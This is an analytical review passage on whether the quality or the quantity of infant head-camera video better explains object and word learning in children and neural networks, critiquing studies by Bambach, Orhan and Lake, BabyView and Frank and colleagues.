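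Parents filled in a checklist of the words their child could say at 15 months and again at 21 months. Over this period, the infants gained an average of 83 names for countable objects, such as "cup" or "dog". Infants who produced more varied images by handling the objects gained more of these words, about 19 more for each additional standard deviation in entropy.

The apparent size of the objects didn't predict vocabulary growth, and neither did the time infants spent looking at or handling them. Variety remained a significant predictor when Slone and colleagues included these measures in the same analysis. This favours variety over size, although a modest effect of size could easily go undetected in a study of 22 infants.

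Slone and colleagues emphasise that only variety produced by the infant's own handling predicted vocabulary growth, but a significant result for handling and a non-significant one for other moments doesn't show that the two differ. The estimate for handling was 83 additional words per unit of entropy. For moments when the infant wasn't handling the object, the estimate was 57, with a 95% confidence interval from −81 to 196, so 83 is well inside that interval. The two measures were also strongly correlated (r = 0.81), meaning that infants with varied views in one situation tended to have them in the other.

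Because the researchers recorded the play six months before the final vocabulary count, the words learned in between can't have caused the varied views. Slone and colleagues acknowledge that a third factor, such as a baby's general development, could still explain both the varied views and the vocabulary growth. But they cite earlier experiments in which the chance to handle objects improved infants' visual memory and discrimination. Those experiments are evidence that handling itself helps, but they don't show that varied images are the reason, because handling also holds a child's attention and provides information through touch. The researchers also didn't test whether the infants with more varied views were better at recognising objects, the step that would connect their vocabulary growth to the networks' results.

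## Does the work show that data quality matters more than quantity?

In the introduction to "Toddler-Inspired Visual Object Learning", Bambach and colleagues write that more training data is "probably always better", and cite a study in which recognition kept improving as training sets grew to billions of images. In the conclusion, they write that a smaller number of carefully selected examples "may be sufficient". These statements can be reconciled if the point is practical. Children and machines have limited time and energy for collecting data, so it helps to know which examples are worth having.

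The researchers also point out that quality and quantity usually rise together. A photo collection has plenty of side views of Toyota sedans, and a large enough one will also have a few pictures of a Model T from odd angles. Such rare pictures help a network generalise, and one way to get them is to collect everything.

The claim about quality could mean at least three things:

- Better images help when the number of images stays the same.
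- A small set of good images can beat a larger set of worse ones.
- Networks don't need large amounts of data.

The 2018 experiments on size and variety compared sets with equal numbers of images, so they only test whether better images help when the number is fixed. Bambach and colleagues didn't train a network on all 10,000 sampled frames to see whether the 5,000 with large toys would do better. In the variety experiment, both selected sets did worse than a random draw, which counts against the claim that careful selection helps. The experiments also can't show that networks need little data, because every network was pretrained on ImageNet. At most, they show that a few thousand frames were enough to adapt a pretrained network to 24 toys.

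### Fewer labels, better networks

The group had tested the trade-off between data quality and quantity more directly in 2017. Bambach and colleagues took 957 toddler frames and 957 parent frames from their 2016 recordings. They gave VGG16 the whole frame instead of cropping out the toys as before, and told it the name of one toy in the frame but not its location. To label several toys, they repeated the frame with a different name each time, so a frame with ten toys could become ten training examples.

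When the researchers labelled only the largest toy in each frame, the networks trained on toddlers' views reached 36% accuracy on the clean test set, and those trained on parents' views reached 13%. The number of examples was nearly the same (917 and 942), but the labelled toy filled an average of 15.6% of the toddler's view and 7.1% of the parent's. The researchers then labelled the two largest toys, the three largest, and so on. Labelling every toy gave the toddlers' networks about ten times as many examples, yet their accuracy fell. It also fell, but less steeply, when the researchers chose the toys to label at random.

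This looks like quality beating quantity, but the extra examples contained no new pictures. The network saw the same picture again with a different answer, and the loss treated each answer as the only correct one. If a frame has k labelled toys and the network gives toy j a score of pⱼ, the frame adds

−Σⱼ ln pⱼ, summed over the k labelled toys

to the error. The scores must add up to 1, so this sum is smallest when each of the k toys gets 1/k. With ten labelled toys, the best possible answer gives each a score of 0.1, and training pushes the network away from recognising any of them confidently. Bambach and colleagues themselves call the extra examples potentially contradictory. The experiment therefore tests what happens when someone adds conflicting labels, which is a different question from what happens when someone adds more good images, or even mediocre ones.

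The group's 2016 networks learned from cut-outs of every toy in the same toddler frames, each with one correct label, and reached 79.6% on the same test. The network design was different and the cut-outs removed the clutter, so conflicting labels don't explain the whole gap. Still, training on every toy did not prevent good accuracy.

One of the 2017 experiments avoids the problem. Bambach and colleagues labelled only the second-largest toy in each frame, or only the third-largest, which keeps the number of examples about the same and gives each picture a single label. The networks trained on toddlers' frames were much less accurate when the label was the second-largest toy instead of the largest. The second-largest toy still filled about 9% of the view on average, more than the largest toy in a typical parent frame, but there was a bigger toy in the same picture. This is better evidence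 that the choice of examples matters, but the experiment again compares training sets of about equal size.

In the last experiment, the researchers labelled only toys above a minimum size. Raising the minimum left fewer examples, especially for parents:

| Toy fills more than | Toddler examples | Parent examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of view | 6,916 | 6,527 |
| 6% | 2,517 | 834 |
| 10% | 1,148 | 181 |
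| 14% | 622 | 60 |
| 18% | 361 | 26 |
| 22% | 225 | 10 |
| 30% | 102 | 2 |

The networks trained on toddlers' views did best with about 800 frames in which the toy filled at least 12% of the view, and stayed fairly accurate with fewer. Bambach and colleagues conclude that networks can learn from a few high-quality examples, and that the parents didn't produce enough of them.

That second conclusion is partly about quantity. When toys filled more than 14% of the view, the toddlers had ten times as many examples as the parents, who had fewer than three per toy. Raising the minimum size also removes conflicting labels. With a minimum of 2%, each toddler frame had about seven labels on average, while at 12% it had fewer than one. Accuracy peaked at about the point where most of the conflicting labels were gone, so the experiment can't separate the effect of removing them from the benefit of larger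 toys.

### How far does one child's video go?

Children learn from far more than 800 pictures. The data that Smith and Slone call massive include every view a child gets of the mother's face or a favourite sippy cup. In head-camera recordings from the first year of life, the three people an infant sees most account for about 80% of the faces. A child may need only one example of a tractor, but by then has spent two years looking at other things.

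In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Orhan and Lake (2023) gave networks a larger share of this experience. They used SAYCam, home recordings from three children who wore head cameras for an hour or two a week from about 6 to 31 months of age. One child contributed 194 hours. The networks had no pretraining and learned by self-supervision.

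Across nine tests, the network trained on this one child's video scored about 70% as well as the same design trained on all of ImageNet, and it matched a network trained on a tenth of ImageNet. At five frames a second, the 194 hours of video contain about 3.5 million frames, while a tenth of ImageNet is about 128,000 photographs, or one for every 27 frames. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, which exaggerates this ratio, and several of the tests used photographs like those in ImageNet. Even so, the child's video was the less efficient training set, because it took many more images to reach the same score.

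Children's video also didn't clearly beat adults' video. A network trained on 200 hours of adult head-camera recordings scored 66% on the same scale, and the networks for the three children scored between 65% and 70%. Orhan and Lake don't think their results necessarily contradict the 2018 paper by Bambach and colleagues. Broad tests could hide finer differences, and Orhan and Lake's recordings differed in too many ways to isolate a cause, whereas the toddlers and parents in the 2018 experiments shared a room and a set of toys.

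More hours of video help less than one might expect. In *The BabyView dataset*, Long, Sparks and colleagues (2024) collected 868 hours of video from 31 families, using a sharper camera that also shows more of what the child is holding. They trained DINOv2, a self-supervised network, from scratch on several collections. They then fitted a simple classifier to its image features and measured how well the classifier sorted photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

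| Training images | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| SAYCam | 52.5% |
| BabyView, 430 hours | 52.2% |
| SAYCam and 430 hours of BabyView | 53.3% |
| SAYCam and 868 hours of BabyView | 53.3% |
| Adult head-camera video (Ego4D) | 54.4% |
| ImageNet | 77.6% |

Accuracy rose as Long and colleagues increased the training data from 1% of the combined child video to all of it, but the last doubling of BabyView added nothing on this measure and one percentage point on another. The sharper pictures didn't help either, so image quality in the ordinary sense did not limit the networks' accuracy. Extending the trend, the researchers estimate that a network would need more than ten million hours of such video (over 2,700 years at ten waking hours a day) to match training on ImageNet.

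An extrapolation that long is shaky, and the test puts networks trained on child video at a disadvantage. The ImageNet network learned from the same kind of photographs it was tested on, and Long and colleagues note that toddlers can't classify all of ImageNet's categories either. But children do learn to recognise objects from a few years of seeing, so something other than the number of hours must explain the gap.

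The learning method may be part of the explanation. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a different kind of network on the same 868 hours. It receives one full video frame and a random tenth of the small patches of a frame from a fraction of a second later, and has to fill in the rest. The full frame shows what everything looks like, so the network can use the few patches to detect what has moved.

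The researchers can then query the network without further training. To find the outline of a cup, they shift one patch of the cup and see which other pixels the network moves with it. Queried this way, the network tracked motion and separated objects from their surroundings nearly as well as systems trained with labels. It also identified which of two points was farther away with over 90% accuracy. A version trained on 132 hours from a single child did about as well on most tasks. Versions that hid equal shares of both frames did much worse on the same video, so how much data a network needs depends heavily on how it learns.

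The result from Aw and colleagues is the best support so far for the idea that large quantities of data are unnecessary. It fits Yu and colleagues' finding that one toddler's play session was nearly enough for learning to tell 24 toys apart. However, Aw and colleagues did not test whether their network can learn categories such as "cup" or "dog", the task on which the networks trained on child video had fallen far behind.

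### Better use of the same recordings

If collecting more child video brings small gains, using the existing video differently may help. One way is to crop frames around where the person is looking, as the 2018 study did. Schaumlöffel, Roig and colleagues (2025) tried this on 64 million frames of adult head-camera video in *Human Gaze Boosts Object-Centered Representation Learning*. Only 45 hours of the recordings had eye tracking, so a separate program predicted where people were looking in the rest.

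Cropping around the gaze raised accuracy on ImageNet from 49.0% to 50.6%. On tests that require finer distinctions, such as between models of car, the average rose from 33.8% to 37.9%, but well over half of that gain came from a single test on breeds of cats and dogs. The networks got worse at recognizing places as the crops got smaller, presumably because a kitchen is harder to identify when the image shows only a cup. Whether cropping improves the data therefore depends on what the network has to learn.

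Schaumlöffel and colleagues also cropped the middle of each frame, ignoring gaze. This worked almost as well. The gaze-centred crops scored less than one point higher on most kinds of test, but about four points higher on recognising a particular object against new backgrounds or from new angles, again largely because of one test. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from cutting away the surroundings, which makes objects larger in the picture. Measured gaze might work better than predicted gaze, because the prediction program is biased towards the middle of the frame.

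Researchers can also change the order of the images without adding any. In *Curriculum Learning with Infant Egocentric Videos*, Sheybani, Hansaria and colleagues (2023) worked with Linda Smith on home recordings from infants aged 2 to 4, 6 to 8 and 10 to 12 months, with about 40 hours from each age group. They trained one set of networks on the three groups from youngest to oldest and another on the same recordings from oldest to youngest. The networks that started with the youngest infants did best on later tests of recognising actions and objects, and those trained in reverse did worst.

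The youngest infants can't yet move around, and their view changes slowly. Indiana University's *ModelVsBaby* describes this view as often dominated by faces, ceilings and other large, stable structures. Sheybani and colleagues suspected that this simplicity explained the advantage of the natural order. They repeated the experiment with single frames instead of video, and with frames chosen to have similar amounts of edge detail at every age. Both changes greatly reduced the advantage.

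The advantage also shrank when the networks trained for longer, so a good order may mainly save training time. Aw and colleagues found little benefit from showing one child's recordings in order of age rather than shuffled. But those recordings began when the child was nine months old, so they lacked the slow early months that had helped most in the infant study. The two studies also used different methods.

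### When a tenth of the data beats all of it

None of this shows that training on a small set works better than training on a larger one that contains it. Frank, Tan and colleagues made that comparison in *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (October 2026), using a version of BabyView that had grown to 2,441 hours of mainly English recordings from 48 children. They paired each utterance with the video frame from that moment, which gave roughly 1.7 million pairs. Their network learned to match words with pictures that occur together. It was then tested on choosing which of four photographs showed a given object, so guessing would score 25%.

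Much of what people say around a child is unrelated to what the child can see. The researchers had a commercial AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rate whether each remark referred to something visible in the frame paired with it, and it picked out about 10% of the pairs. A network trained on these pairs alone scored 88.8%, compared with 81.6% for one trained on all the pairs. Removing these pairs from the full collection sharply reduced accuracy, while removing an equal number of other pairs, matched for length and for how common their nouns were, slightly improved it.

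This is good evidence that a small set can beat a larger one, but the kind of quality differs from that in the toddler experiments. Frank and colleagues selected pairs in which the words fitted the picture, rather than pictures in which objects looked large or varied. The closest parallel is the 2017 study, where accuracy also improved when misleading labels disappeared. It is still unknown whether a subset selected only by its views would beat the full collection. In the nearest result, Tsutsui and colleagues' mixtures of typical and rare views beat random samples of everyday photographs, but only for sets of equal size.

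Frank and colleagues also found that quantity mattered. Accuracy rose with the number of pairs, and when that number was held constant, it made little difference whether the recordings came from one child or many. They had to record and rate all the pairs before they could select the best tenth, so filtering reduced the amount of training but not the amount of data collection. A toddler, by contrast, selects the view by picking up a toy, before anyone records it.

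The 88.8% accuracy also depended on a visual network already trained on about 1.7 billion internet images. When Frank and colleagues replaced it with one trained only on BabyView, filtering the pairs still helped, but accuracy was far lower at every amount of data.
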